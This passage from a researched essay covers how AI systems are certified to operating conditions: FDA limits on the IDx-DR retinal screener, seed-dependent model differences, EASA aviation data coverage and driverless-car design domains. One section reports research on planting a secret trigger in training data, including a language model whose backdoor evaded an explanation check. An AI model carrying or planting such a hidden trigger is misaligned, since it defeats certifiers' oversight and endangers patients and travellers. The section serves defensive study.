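Medical regulators already have to decide what happens when the camera used with an AI changes. *Diabetic retinopathy* is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. It can cause blindness, and treatment works best if doctors find it early. Clinics screen for it with a *fundus camera*, which photographs the retina. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that reads these photographs without a doctor. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker now calls it LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*) and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, 2026).

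### The approved conditions

The authorisation resembles a certificate that applies only under stated conditions. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced on a private site as Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the software to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinics may use it only to detect "more than mild" retinopathy. They must send two colour photographs of each eye, in focus and at least 1,000 pixels wide and high, taken with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400.

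Only the pixel count and the patient's age are measured on a scale. A temperature limit of 49 °C also covers 45 °C, and engineers can usually predict what a radio will do at 45 °C. Camera models can't be ordered this way, so a good result with the NW400 does not carry over to another model.

The FDA also wrote rules for later products of the same type. Makers must test under the expected conditions of use, describe how the camera's characteristics affect performance, and measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. The rules set no minimum scores. Like Method 501.7 for heat, they specify what to measure and leave the pass criterion to be set for each product, but here the FDA reviews that criterion.

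### The trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before took the photographs after four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed pictures with a different camera, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's answers.

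The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the software clears. The figures below are corrected for the extra people with high blood sugar whom the clinics deliberately recruited.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Threshold set beforehand |
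|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% |

Both estimates met their thresholds, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below its threshold because only 198 of the 819 people had the disease. The data therefore do not support an envelope claim with a maximum miss rate of 15% at 95% confidence. They rule out only miss rates above about 18%.

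A nearly identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less experienced photographers and less selective recruitment. They also used a stricter reference, since the professional's pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina and showed depth. Part of the drop therefore comes from a change in which cases counted as missed.

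Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately protects the certificate against label shift, a change in how common the disease is. Both rates can stay the same while the chance that a flagged patient has the disease changes. In the trial, about 73% of the people the software flagged had the disease. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, the same rates would make only about 51% of the flags correct.

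In a separate study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each with two cameras. The software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them, and for the other person one answer differed from the rest. Both cameras were NW400s, so the study is good evidence that one NW400 can replace another, but it isn't evidence about other models.

### Rejected photographs

IDx-DR checks the quality of each photograph and prompts the operator to retake it if the quality is too low. In the trial, 64.7% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 23.6% needed drops to widen their pupils. After up to five retries, the software gave a result for 96.1% of the participants the Wisconsin readers could grade. Of the 33 people it could not assess, ten had the disease. The label's instructions are to retest or refer such patients, which is safe as long as the patient gets to a specialist.

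Google's retinopathy software was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, but clinics in Thailand had trouble supplying images of the quality it required. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem, drawing on observations of and interviews with nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the software. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

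The Thai figure is based on images and the 96.1% on patients after retries, so the two systems may differ less than they appear to. More than a third of participants in the American trial needed at least one retry.

A filter of this kind keeps a model within its operating envelope by refusing inputs outside it. Accuracy on the remaining images can then be high even if the system refuses too many images to be of much use to the clinic. A radio that switches off at 45 °C to protect itself would fail a test that requires it to operate at 49 °C, and an AI certificate likewise needs a limit on refusals. IDx's plan set such a limit by requiring staff to get usable photographs from at least 80% of patients.

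*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later Thai study of Google's software, in which specialists checked every image from 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate for retinopathy that threatened sight. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons including retinopathy, unreadable images and poor eyesight. Google says its model has now supported more than 600,000 screenings.

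Image quality still depends on the setting. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that, in a Temple University study, photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A test using only eye-clinic photographs would not have shown this difference.

### New software, new cameras and monitoring

The maker of IDx-DR tested version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in 2022, on stored photographs from the original trial's participants instead of running a new trial. Innolitics lists a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, and the clearance still covered only the NW400 camera. Reusing photographs is easier than running a new trial, but if developers can see the results while they adjust the software, they may tune it to those particular patients.

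The maker had to test its system on new patients when it developed a version for a handheld camera, which takes one photograph per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study, which recruited patients at eight primary care sites in 2023 and followed a design discussed with the FDA. The makers of a rival system, AEYE-DS, also relied on new patients. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of that system with more than 1,200 people.

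The FDA asks for much less evidence when a doctor will read the images. In April 2025, it cleared a fundus camera with a 15-megapixel sensor as substantially equivalent to one with a 2.1-megapixel sensor (FDA, 2025). The new camera's maker submitted bench tests of safety and optical performance but no patient study. Doctors can adapt to a sharper image or a slightly different colour, but a trained model may not.

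Approval for one camera is a serious restriction in practice. Thailand's national screening programme used at least seven models, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*. Testing seven cameras, each in a trial the size of the American one, would require more than 6,000 patients.

The FDA's rules for this type of product also require the maker to write a protocol stating how large a change in the software's specifications could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change of that size requires a new submission before sale. The maker must also review and document smaller design changes, even if the FDA never sees them. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to approve some future changes in advance, under a *predetermined change control plan*. In its December 2024 final guidance, the FDA asks makers of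 AI devices to describe each planned change, the tests the changed model must pass, and the likely effects on patients.

Monitoring of devices in use is less developed. Manufacturers must report injuries and certain malfunctions, but a missed case of retinopathy may not be discovered for years, and by then nobody may connect it with the software. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

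Screening programmes can find missed cases by checking a sample of the patients the software clears. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) describes an English evaluation of 20,258 screenings that supports a scheme in which people review every positive result and a random 10% of the negative ones. In the IDx-DR trial, about 4.3% of the people the software cleared had the disease. If a programme cleared 1,000 people a month at that rate, a 10% sample would contain about four missed cases. A new camera that doubled the rate would raise this to about nine. It would take several months' samples to distinguish the two rates reliably.

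### Equal scores, different models

A retrained model can behave differently on a new camera even if its scores on the old one have not changed. The cause is *underspecification*, which means that several different models can fit the training data and score equally well on the standard test. Similarly, many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10, because the equation fixes only their sum.

Suppose every haemorrhage in the training photographs is both darker and redder than the retina around it. A model can score equally well by relying on darkness, redness or both. If a new camera records reds weakly, a model that relies on redness will miss haemorrhages that a model relying on darkness would detect. Which model the developers get may depend on the *random seed*, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values.

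D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested this with retinal photographs from the United States and India. They trained ten models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed for the last stage of training. They then tested each model on photographs from four familiar camera types and a fifth that was absent from the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random diseased case than to a random healthy one.

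The ten AUCs varied more on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation would be expected because the unfamiliar camera's test set was smaller, with 287 cases against 3,712. After allowing for that, D'Amour and colleagues found a difference of 2.47 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about 0.7% of the time. They also compared two of the models on how closely their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two were nearly identical on each familiar camera but clearly different on the unfamiliar one. This is fairly strong evidence that the seed mattered, although it comes from one unfamiliar camera and one training recipe.

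They repeated the exercise with ImageNet classifiers, retraining a ResNet-50 with 50 seeds. They also ran the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger model first trained on a much larger set of images. The corruptions come from ImageNet-C at severity 5, and the figures in brackets are standard deviations across seeds.

| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy, % | BiT accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
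| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would be about half a point apart on clean images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. The larger model was more accurate under every condition, but its accuracy still varied by seed, and it varied most under a different condition than the ResNets' did.

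Choosing the model with the best clean score would not have helped, because D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under any of the corruptions. This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. Their models ranged from poor to excellent, and across such a range better models usually also do better after a shift. The line predicts nearly the same result for models with nearly the same clean score, so it cannot explain the remaining differences between them.

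D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in models they trained to predict kidney injury from hospital records. After training, they altered the recorded time of day and the mix of laboratory tests. In one comparison of two models that differed only by random seed, this switched 1,417 of one model's predictions and 1,560 of the other's from "at risk" to "not at risk". Only 570 of these switched predictions were common to both models.

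### A proof that test data can miss a difference

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that such differences can be as large as one likes. They show that two models can match on accuracy, sensitivity and every other measure that a certifier could calculate from the inputs, the right answers and the models' outputs on the certification data, while one is far less accurate in use.

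The proof builds the two models. The first gives each input x a score s(x). The second adds one term:

> s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

Here v is a *dormant* feature, meaning it equals zero for every input in the certification data, and W is a weight. For a retinal model, v might be the strength of a ring of reflected light that appears in a new camera's photographs but never in the NW400's. On NW400 photographs the extra term is always zero, so the two models give every patient the same score, and no statistic based on those scores can distinguish them. Suppose W is 8 and a score above zero means "refer". If v is 1 in a healthy patient's photograph from the new camera, and the first model gives a score of −3, the second gives +5 and the patient is sent to a specialist unnecessarily. By choosing W and the share of inputs with the ring, one can produce any loss of accuracy below 50 percentage points.

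Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on artificial data with 12 features and W = 8. The two models made identical predictions on the certification data, but in use one was 82% accurate and the other 41%.

Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge that the weight was planted by hand, and they call the construction an "existence witness", not a claim about typical models. It is realistic for sabotage, where an attacker trains a model to react to a secret trigger. They also prove a version for nearly dormant features. The closer such a feature is to constant in the certification data, the closer the two models' test results are.

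Ordinary training could leave a milder form of the same fault. If an input is always zero during training, its weight is never adjusted in response to the data. Unless the developers use a common technique that shrinks unused weights towards zero, the weight stays at its random starting value, which differs from seed to seed. The theorem does not indicate how large the resulting errors would be, so the spreads measured by D'Amour and colleagues are better evidence for typical models.

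The theorem also covers only what a certifier can learn from the certification data. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifiers need access to a model's internals to rule out this kind of failure before use, and so cannot rule it out for models available only through an online service. That conclusion is too strong for an envelope test, because a tester without access to the internals can still submit photographs from the new camera, and the two models will give different answers. Environmental engineers likewise heat a radio instead of studying how it behaves at room temperature. But no tester can submit examples of a condition that nobody has thought of.

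### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues propose certifying a model for a *competence envelope*, the set of operating conditions in which its predictions are reliable enough and it still relies on its inputs in roughly the same proportions as an approved reference. The envelope has four axes: drift in the data, scarcity of training data, tampering, and reduced computing resources. Scarcity is a property of the model's training, so it would not appear in a list of service conditions. Drift is a statistical distance from earlier data, so, as with Lohn's bands, an operator cannot tell which physical change caused it.

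The scheme was tried on a model that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. The two criteria failed under different conditions. The model's prediction sets should contain the right answer 90% of the time. They did so 93% of the time in January and 82% by May. The model's reasons for its predictions hardly changed over those months, but they shifted considerably when the training set shrank from 4,000 messages to 300.

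The evidence on sabotage is weaker. When Shakhovska and colleagues planted a secret cue in the training messages, accuracy on matching test data rose from 73% to 89%, and attackers could get 88% of their messages misclassified. The measure of changed reasons rose with the strength of the attack, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed below their limit of 0.20, so the sabotaged model would have passed. In a small language model with a planted trigger phrase, the check of reasons missed the sabotage completely because they ran it only on clean text. Inspecting a model's internals can miss the same sabotage as testing its outputs if both use the same inputs.

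### Hidden differences in hardware

Tests can miss differences in hardware too. A factory might switch to a cheaper rubber seal that performs identically at every tested temperature but cracks at a lower one. The closest counterpart to the theorem involved a machine's software. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had found the excess emissions by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, without reading the code.

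Honest manufacturers can control most hidden differences between radios by specifying the material of each part, inspecting deliveries and taking sample units apart. If a supplier changes the rubber, engineers know to retest the radio in the cold. A machine-learning developer who retrains a model with a different random seed has no parts list to compare, and cannot tell from the new weights whether to retest for reflections, colour or something else. Retraining is therefore more like changing the design than producing another unit. A certificate should apply to one set of trained weights. The IDx-DR trial tested one such set, because the company locked the software before recruiting anyone.

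Testing each trained model on every listed camera would catch the differences that D'Amour and colleagues measured. Stored photographs make this practical, provided that developers choose between models on one set of patients and certify the chosen model on another. If several models trained with different random seeds disagree about a new camera's photographs, the training data did not determine how to read them. A certifier can detect this disagreement before any expert has graded the photographs. Agreement is less informative, because all the models may have learned the same mistake.

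Inspection is easiest when designers have divided a system into parts with separate jobs. IDx-DR has detectors for several signs of retinopathy, including haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs. A certifier could run each detector on photographs from a new camera and find out which ones fail. Most of the detectors are neural networks, though, and these could still depend on features that only the old camera produces.

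## Aircraft vision systems: operating conditions as test parameters

The FDA approved IDx-DR for one model of camera, a condition that can't be expressed as a numerical range. Aviation regulators want more detail, so they ask developers to break a system's operating conditions into parameters, give each one a range, and show that their data cover those ranges. This is probably the most literal adaptation of an environmental test envelope to AI so far. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla et al., 2023) illustrates the approach with an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of speed and altitude at which it can safely fly.

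Two documents set out the approach: guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and a process standard from a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. EUROCAE calls the standard ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

### From flight conditions to data requirements

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) starts from the *operational domain*, the conditions in which the whole system has to work. Developers then derive a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component, i.e. the trained model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

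The component's ODD can differ from the system's. It may need parameters that don't apply at system level, such as camera contrast or the blur caused by vibration. Its ranges may be narrower if the model performs too poorly in the worst weather, in which case the system has to detect when conditions fall outside them. Occasionally a range is wider, because training on examples from beyond the system's limit can improve performance within it. A range can also depend on another parameter. For example, a landing system might have to recognise a runway from 5 km away in clear air but only from 1 km in haze.

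The last step is to turn the ODD into requirements for the data, including their accuracy, origin, labelling, completeness and representativeness. The last two correspond to parts of an envelope test. *Completeness* means the data cover every part of the ODD, and *representativeness* means they have the same distribution as the inputs in service.

*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by the Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, works through a hypothetical example in which a camera on a tanker aircraft has to find F-15 and F-16 fighters approaching to refuel. The paper develops one of the example's operating conditions as follows.

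| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Work under clear and cloudy skies |
| Learned component | Work on cloudy mornings, sunny mornings, cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons |
| Data | Each of the four makes up 25% of the images, which developers sort by average brightness |

An auditor can trace the 25% rule to real sky conditions, much as a buyer can trace a radio's test temperature to conditions on a dock in the Persian Gulf. But equal shares are better for covering the range of conditions than for matching how often each occurs in service. If most refuelling takes place on sunny afternoons, the average score on these images will not predict the average score in service.

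An image's average brightness is also a poor measure of the weather, because the same system has to work over both sea and desert. A cloudy afternoon over pale sand may look as bright as a sunny morning over dark water. The time of the flight and a weather report would be better evidence than brightness.

### Draft rules

Neither document is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). The proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025).

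The 2024 issue of EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue, which adds *advanced automation*, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

ED-324 has been delayed repeatedly. The committee began work in 2019, and its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to a meeting of the US aviation regulator, gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

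The first issue will apply only to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in service. Aviation engineers grade functions by the worst effect of a failure, from A, the most severe, to E, and the draft excludes grades A and B. A landing system whose error could destroy the aircraft would be grade A.

### Parameters for a drone detector

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) applies part of the draft standard to a real product. The system uses a radar and a camera on the ground to spot drones entering a sensitive area, and its learned component finds the drones in the camera's images. Despite the paper's title, no authority certified the system. The engineers wrote scenarios with experts, turned them into limits for the whole system, and then derived limits for the images.

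| Applies to | Parameter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| System | Type of drone | Two or four rotors |
| System | Size of drone | 0.5 to 1 m |
| System | Distance | Up to 800 m |
| System | Surroundings | Urban, suburban or countryside |
| System | Time of day | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. |
| System | Lighting | Sunny to slightly cloudy |
| Image | Size of drone | 20 to 400 pixels across, with 95% under 100 |
| Image | Position of drone | Evenly spread across the picture |
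| Image | Background detail | Main patterns repeat at intervals of more than 20 pixels |
| Image | Average brightness | Within set limits |

Some of these ranges conflict. One scenario takes place in winter, when Europe is dark long before 10 p.m., but the lighting range includes no darkness. The hours would have to depend on the season.

The engineers kept some rare cases in the ODD, such as a drone painted green to hide against grass. They treated distant airliners, which can look like small drones, as outliers, and they suggest keeping such sightings rare by not installing the system near airports.

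Belcaid and colleagues plotted how the images were distributed along each parameter. Drone sizes were acceptable, but 70% of the drones were in a small area at the centre of the picture. A network trained on these images might miss a drone coming in from the side. The engineers therefore added more background around each photograph and cropped the result at random, keeping the drone in the frame. They also pasted drones onto other backgrounds, varied the brightness and combined pictures into mosaics. The final dataset was more than three times as large as the original, with drones spread evenly across the picture.

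To pass, the system had to reach at least 90% accuracy in the two nearer zones and 80% in the farthest, keep false alarms and missed drones each below 20%, and respond within 50 milliseconds. Belcaid and colleagues give no measured accuracy, so their paper is evidence that engineers can specify such an envelope and fit data to it, but not that the detector works throughout it.

Belcaid and colleagues report that the network took 15 milliseconds after they optimised it, apparently for one section, or *tile*, of the picture. The farthest zone needs eight tiles, which would take 120 milliseconds if processed one after another. They state that they met the limit, but they give no time for all eight tiles.

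### Counting combinations

A dataset can pass a check of each parameter separately and still have large gaps. It might include many distant drones and many pictures taken at dusk, but no distant drone at dusk. One method EASA suggests is to divide the ODD into cells, each a combination of one level of every parameter, and count the examples in each cell.

Ten parameters at five levels each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, cells. Testing every cell with the first section's 299 inputs would take about 2.9 billion inputs.

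Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, chose it because it has only five inputs, all of them simple. They divided these as follows:

- difference in altitude: 100 levels
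- the aircraft's own rate of climb or descent: 32
- the other aircraft's rate: 32
- time until the two are closest: 60
- the system's previous advice: 9

The product is 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues first assumed that the other aircraft flies level and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000. Next they removed encounters that could not end in a near-collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends by at most 3,200 feet per minute covers about 53 feet per second, and a near-collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. With τ seconds left, only altitude differences up to

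> 100 + 53.3 × τ feet

are dangerous. At ten seconds the limit is 633 feet. Removing everything above it, along with encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, left 76,416 cells.

The first exclusion is sound because it follows from the limits of the aircraft. The second is doubtful because it could hide a dangerous fault. An aircraft that is 150 feet above another and climbing is safe if its pilot carries on, but a faulty system might issue an instruction to descend, and no test in the remaining cells would reveal this. Ignoring the previous advice likewise hides any fault that appears only after one particular instruction.

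Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The rows fell into 3.36% of the 192,000 cells and 2.62% of the 76,416. An even spread would have put about ten rows in each of the 192,000 cells. The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD, but it shows that a large dataset can leave most of an envelope empty. The method also produces a list of the empty cells, which engineers can use to plan new simulations.

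### Pairwise coverage

A standard way for software testers to save effort is to choose tests so that every pair of levels from different conditions occurs together at least once, instead of testing every combination. With three conditions at two levels each, this takes four tests instead of eight.

| Test | Air | Light | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Dry |
| 2 | Clear | Dusk | Wet |
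| 3 | Fog | Day | Wet |
| 4 | Fog | Dusk | Dry |

Test 4 will reveal the problem if a runway detector fails whenever there is fog at dusk, but none of the four tests will if it fails only when the runway is also wet.

The reduction in tests is much greater for larger problems. Ten parameters at five levels each have 9.8 million possible combinations but only 1,125 pairs of levels. Each test covers 45 pairs, so about 50 well-chosen tests can cover them all. Covering every set of three levels takes a few hundred tests.

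Pairwise testing assumes that failures depend on only one or two conditions, which is often reasonable for ordinary software. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failures in several kinds of program and found that one or two conditions triggered most of them, and that none needed more than six. A typical bug is in a branch of code that runs only when a few conditions hold.

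A neural network combines all its inputs at once instead of having separate branches for particular conditions, so several mild difficulties can add up. Suppose a detector's score is normally 11 points above its threshold, and each of ten conditions takes off 2 points at its worst level. Any six conditions at their worst would then cause a failure, although no two would. Tests in a pairwise set average only two conditions at their worst, and a set of 50 would probably include no test with six. Testers can fix this particular problem by adding one test with all ten at their worst.

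VerticalCAS is a harder case because the danger depends on a particular combination of three values. An aircraft 600 feet above another and descending at 3,200 feet per minute reaches the other's altitude in about 11 seconds. That is an emergency if the two will also be close horizontally in 11 seconds, but not if they will only be close in 50, when the first aircraft will be far below. For the three inputs that Stefani and colleagues kept, 6,000 tests would cover every pair of levels but leave 97% of the three-way combinations untested. Covering every three-way combination would require testing all 192,000 cells, the same number as exhaustive testing.

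This shows that the task can depend on three conditions together, whatever method engineers use to solve it, but not how often trained networks fail on three-way combinations. A certifier can sometimes find such dependencies in advance from the physics, as Stefani and colleagues did, but for images there is usually no equation to work from.

### Between the test points

A laboratory tests a unit at −55 °C and +70 °C, the limits of one DO-160 category, but not at every temperature in between. Ten parameters have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations in which each parameter is at one end of its range. Testing them all would be feasible, but it is useful only if performance is worst at one of those combinations.

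The drone detector shows how software can create a weak spot in the middle of a range. Its network accepts pictures 640 pixels wide, but the camera's pictures are 1,920 wide, so the engineers cut each one into tiles. Networks often miss objects at the edge of a tile. Three tiles without overlap would have seams 640 and 1,280 pixels from the left, and a tester who placed drones at the left edge, centre and right edge of the picture would not test either seam. Belcaid and colleagues dealt with the seams by overlapping the tiles. In the farthest zone the overlap is about 190 pixels, wider than most drones appear.

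Distance has a similar break. For the nearer zones, the system uses three larger tiles and shrinks them to fit the network, but it leaves the tiles for the farthest zone at full size. A drone that leaves the farthest zone as it approaches therefore becomes about 40% smaller in the image the network receives. Belcaid and colleagues report that both arrangements perform about equally well, but a careful tester would still place drones just inside and just outside the boundary. Engineers who know how a system processes its inputs can find breaks like these, much as they can look up the resonances of a circuit board, but they have no comparable list of the breaks a network acquires in training.

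Choosing a cell size therefore also means assuming that the system behaves the same way throughout the cell. In the VerticalCAS study, each altitude level spans 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. That is a sensible size for an aircraft, but the network is not guaranteed to give the same advice throughout those 30 feet. Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains a single example, and they acknowledge that this shows only that someone tested there, not that the system behaves correctly. For a network with only five numerical inputs, a proof of the kind described in the section on certificates could sometimes cover the whole cell.

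### One cell, countless scenes

The five parameters are the entire input to VerticalCAS, so two encounters with the same five values are identical to the network. For a camera, the parameters only summarise the input. A 640 × 640 colour image contains 1,228,800 values, and ten parameters leave nearly all of them unspecified.

One cell for a runway detector might cover pictures taken 1 km from the runway, in light haze, at midday. It includes a newly painted runway in a desert, a runway whose markings have disappeared under tyre rubber, and one with snow along its edges. Some pictures also show a parallel taxiway or a straight road that looks much like the runway. A detector might find the desert runway every time but mistake the taxiway for the snow-edged runway. Testing it on one picture from the cell, or even on 299 pictures of the desert runway, would not reveal the problem.

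Specifying a temperature leaves other details open, such as the air speed around a radio, but engineers know which of those details matter, whereas nobody has a complete list of the details that matter in an image. EASA accepts that developers cannot codify all possible backgrounds, and that checking parameters such as altitude or brightness may be "too shallow" for images.

EASA suggests several additional checks. Developers can compress the images to two or three dimensions, plot them and look for empty areas. They can also build a program that estimates the probability that a dataset belongs to the intended distribution, and test it on data from inside and outside that distribution. Both checks can expose an obvious omission, such as a dataset without snow, but they can't show that the dataset is complete, because the plot discards most of the information in each image and developers can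 test the program only on the kinds of outside data they have thought of. EASA concludes that judging completeness takes extensive expert work in each case.

Artificially enlarged datasets make the problem easy to overlook. Moving a drone from the centre of a picture to the corner fills an empty part of the position range, but the drone and the light stay the same. Belcaid and colleagues also describe splitting their data into training and test sets after enlarging it, and do not mention keeping all versions of a photograph in the same set. Unless they did, the network may have been tested on altered versions of photographs used in training. EASA's rule that the two sets must share no data point does not clearly exclude this, since the cropped pictures are not identical.

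### Generalisation bounds

Because nobody can list every scene, EASA also asks for a statistical guarantee. A *generalisation bound* limits the gap between a model's error rate during development and its error rate in service. One classic version is

> gap < √{[d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N}

where N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The *VC dimension*, d, measures how flexible the type of model is, meaning how many arbitrary labels it could fit perfectly. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a million examples and δ at 5%, the gap is below about 9 percentage points.

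For neural networks, d is usually at least as large as the number of weights. If d is 10 million, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points would take about 35 billion training images. EASA acknowledges that for large models, such bounds are often too loose unless the amount of data is unreasonably large.

It therefore allows developers to derive bounds from the test set instead, where the flexibility of the model does not matter. By one standard formula, the error rate in service exceeds the error rate on N fresh test inputs by at most

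> √[ln(1/δ) / 2N]

With 10,000 inputs and δ at 5%, this is 1.2 percentage points, which would be precise enough for many certificates.

Both formulas assume that the examples are independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in service. Images from aircraft video are rarely independent. Belcaid and colleagues point out that several pictures of one drone's approach amount to one intrusion. If 10,000 test pictures come from 50 landings, and the pictures within each landing are nearly alike, the effective sample is closer to 50 and the margin is about 17 points.

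The second half of the assumption is a more serious problem, because the bound applies in service only if the test images are representative, and EASA has no conclusive way to check that for images. If the tests included no snow-covered runways, the formula would still give 1.2 points, and the detector might fail at the first airport with snow. Applying the bound separately to each cell would help with conditions on the list, but every cell would need a full sample.

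A runway detector has one advantage over a drone detector: runways don't move, and all of them are mapped. A certifier could limit approval to named runways, as the FDA limited IDx-DR to a named camera, and require pictures from each runway in different seasons and weather. The background would then be one of the listed conditions. Vehicles, roadworks and fresh paint would still change the scene from one landing to the next.

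## Driverless cars at the edge of their operating conditions

Roadworks can cause a driverless car to make mistakes even on a road it has mapped and driven many times. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways because they kept driving into closed lanes. Yet by Waymo's own analysis, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

### Writing down the conditions

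SAE J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and the term "operational design domain" (ODD). A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving within its ODD and has to bring the car to safety by itself if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system could drive wherever and whenever a person could. J3016 only defines terms, so it doesn't specify how to write an ODD or how well a car must drive within it.

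ISO 34503, published in 2023, sorts operating conditions under three main headings. *Scenery* covers the road, including junctions, lane markings and temporary features such as roadworks. *Environmental conditions* include rain, fog and light. *Dynamic elements* are the other traffic and the car's speed. Developers divide each heading into narrower attributes and set limits on them.

Public descriptions of permits are much shorter. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) describes a permit for testing day and night on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gives the same top speed limit for Waymo's driverless test cars. The fuller entry below is for an imaginary robotaxi, and only the 65 mph figure comes from those permits.

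| Attribute | Within the ODD | How the car can check |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Mapped roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph | Map and position |
| Time | Any | – |
| Rain | Up to 7 mm per hour | Weather service, rain sensor |
| Visibility | At least 150 m | Weather service, cameras |
| Flooding | No standing water on roads with limits of 40 mph or more | Flood warnings, cameras |
| Roadworks | Open lanes beside a closed lane, but never the closed lane | Closure notices, cameras |
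| Traffic control | Lights, signs and officers' hand signals | Cameras |

A rain sensor works regardless of how well the car is driving, just as a thermometer in a heat test works regardless of how well the equipment being tested performs. But the car depends largely on the same cameras and software to drive and to detect a closed lane or a hand signal. A single fault can make it drive into a closed lane and also prevent it from detecting that it has left its operational design domain (ODD).

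Developers must also decide how an ODD treats conditions it doesn't mention. A *permissive* ODD allows every condition it doesn't exclude, including any the developers forgot. A *restrictive* ODD allows only the conditions it lists. This is safer in principle, but the car may keep driving in a condition nobody thought of, because nobody designed it to detect that condition.

### What UL 4600 asks for

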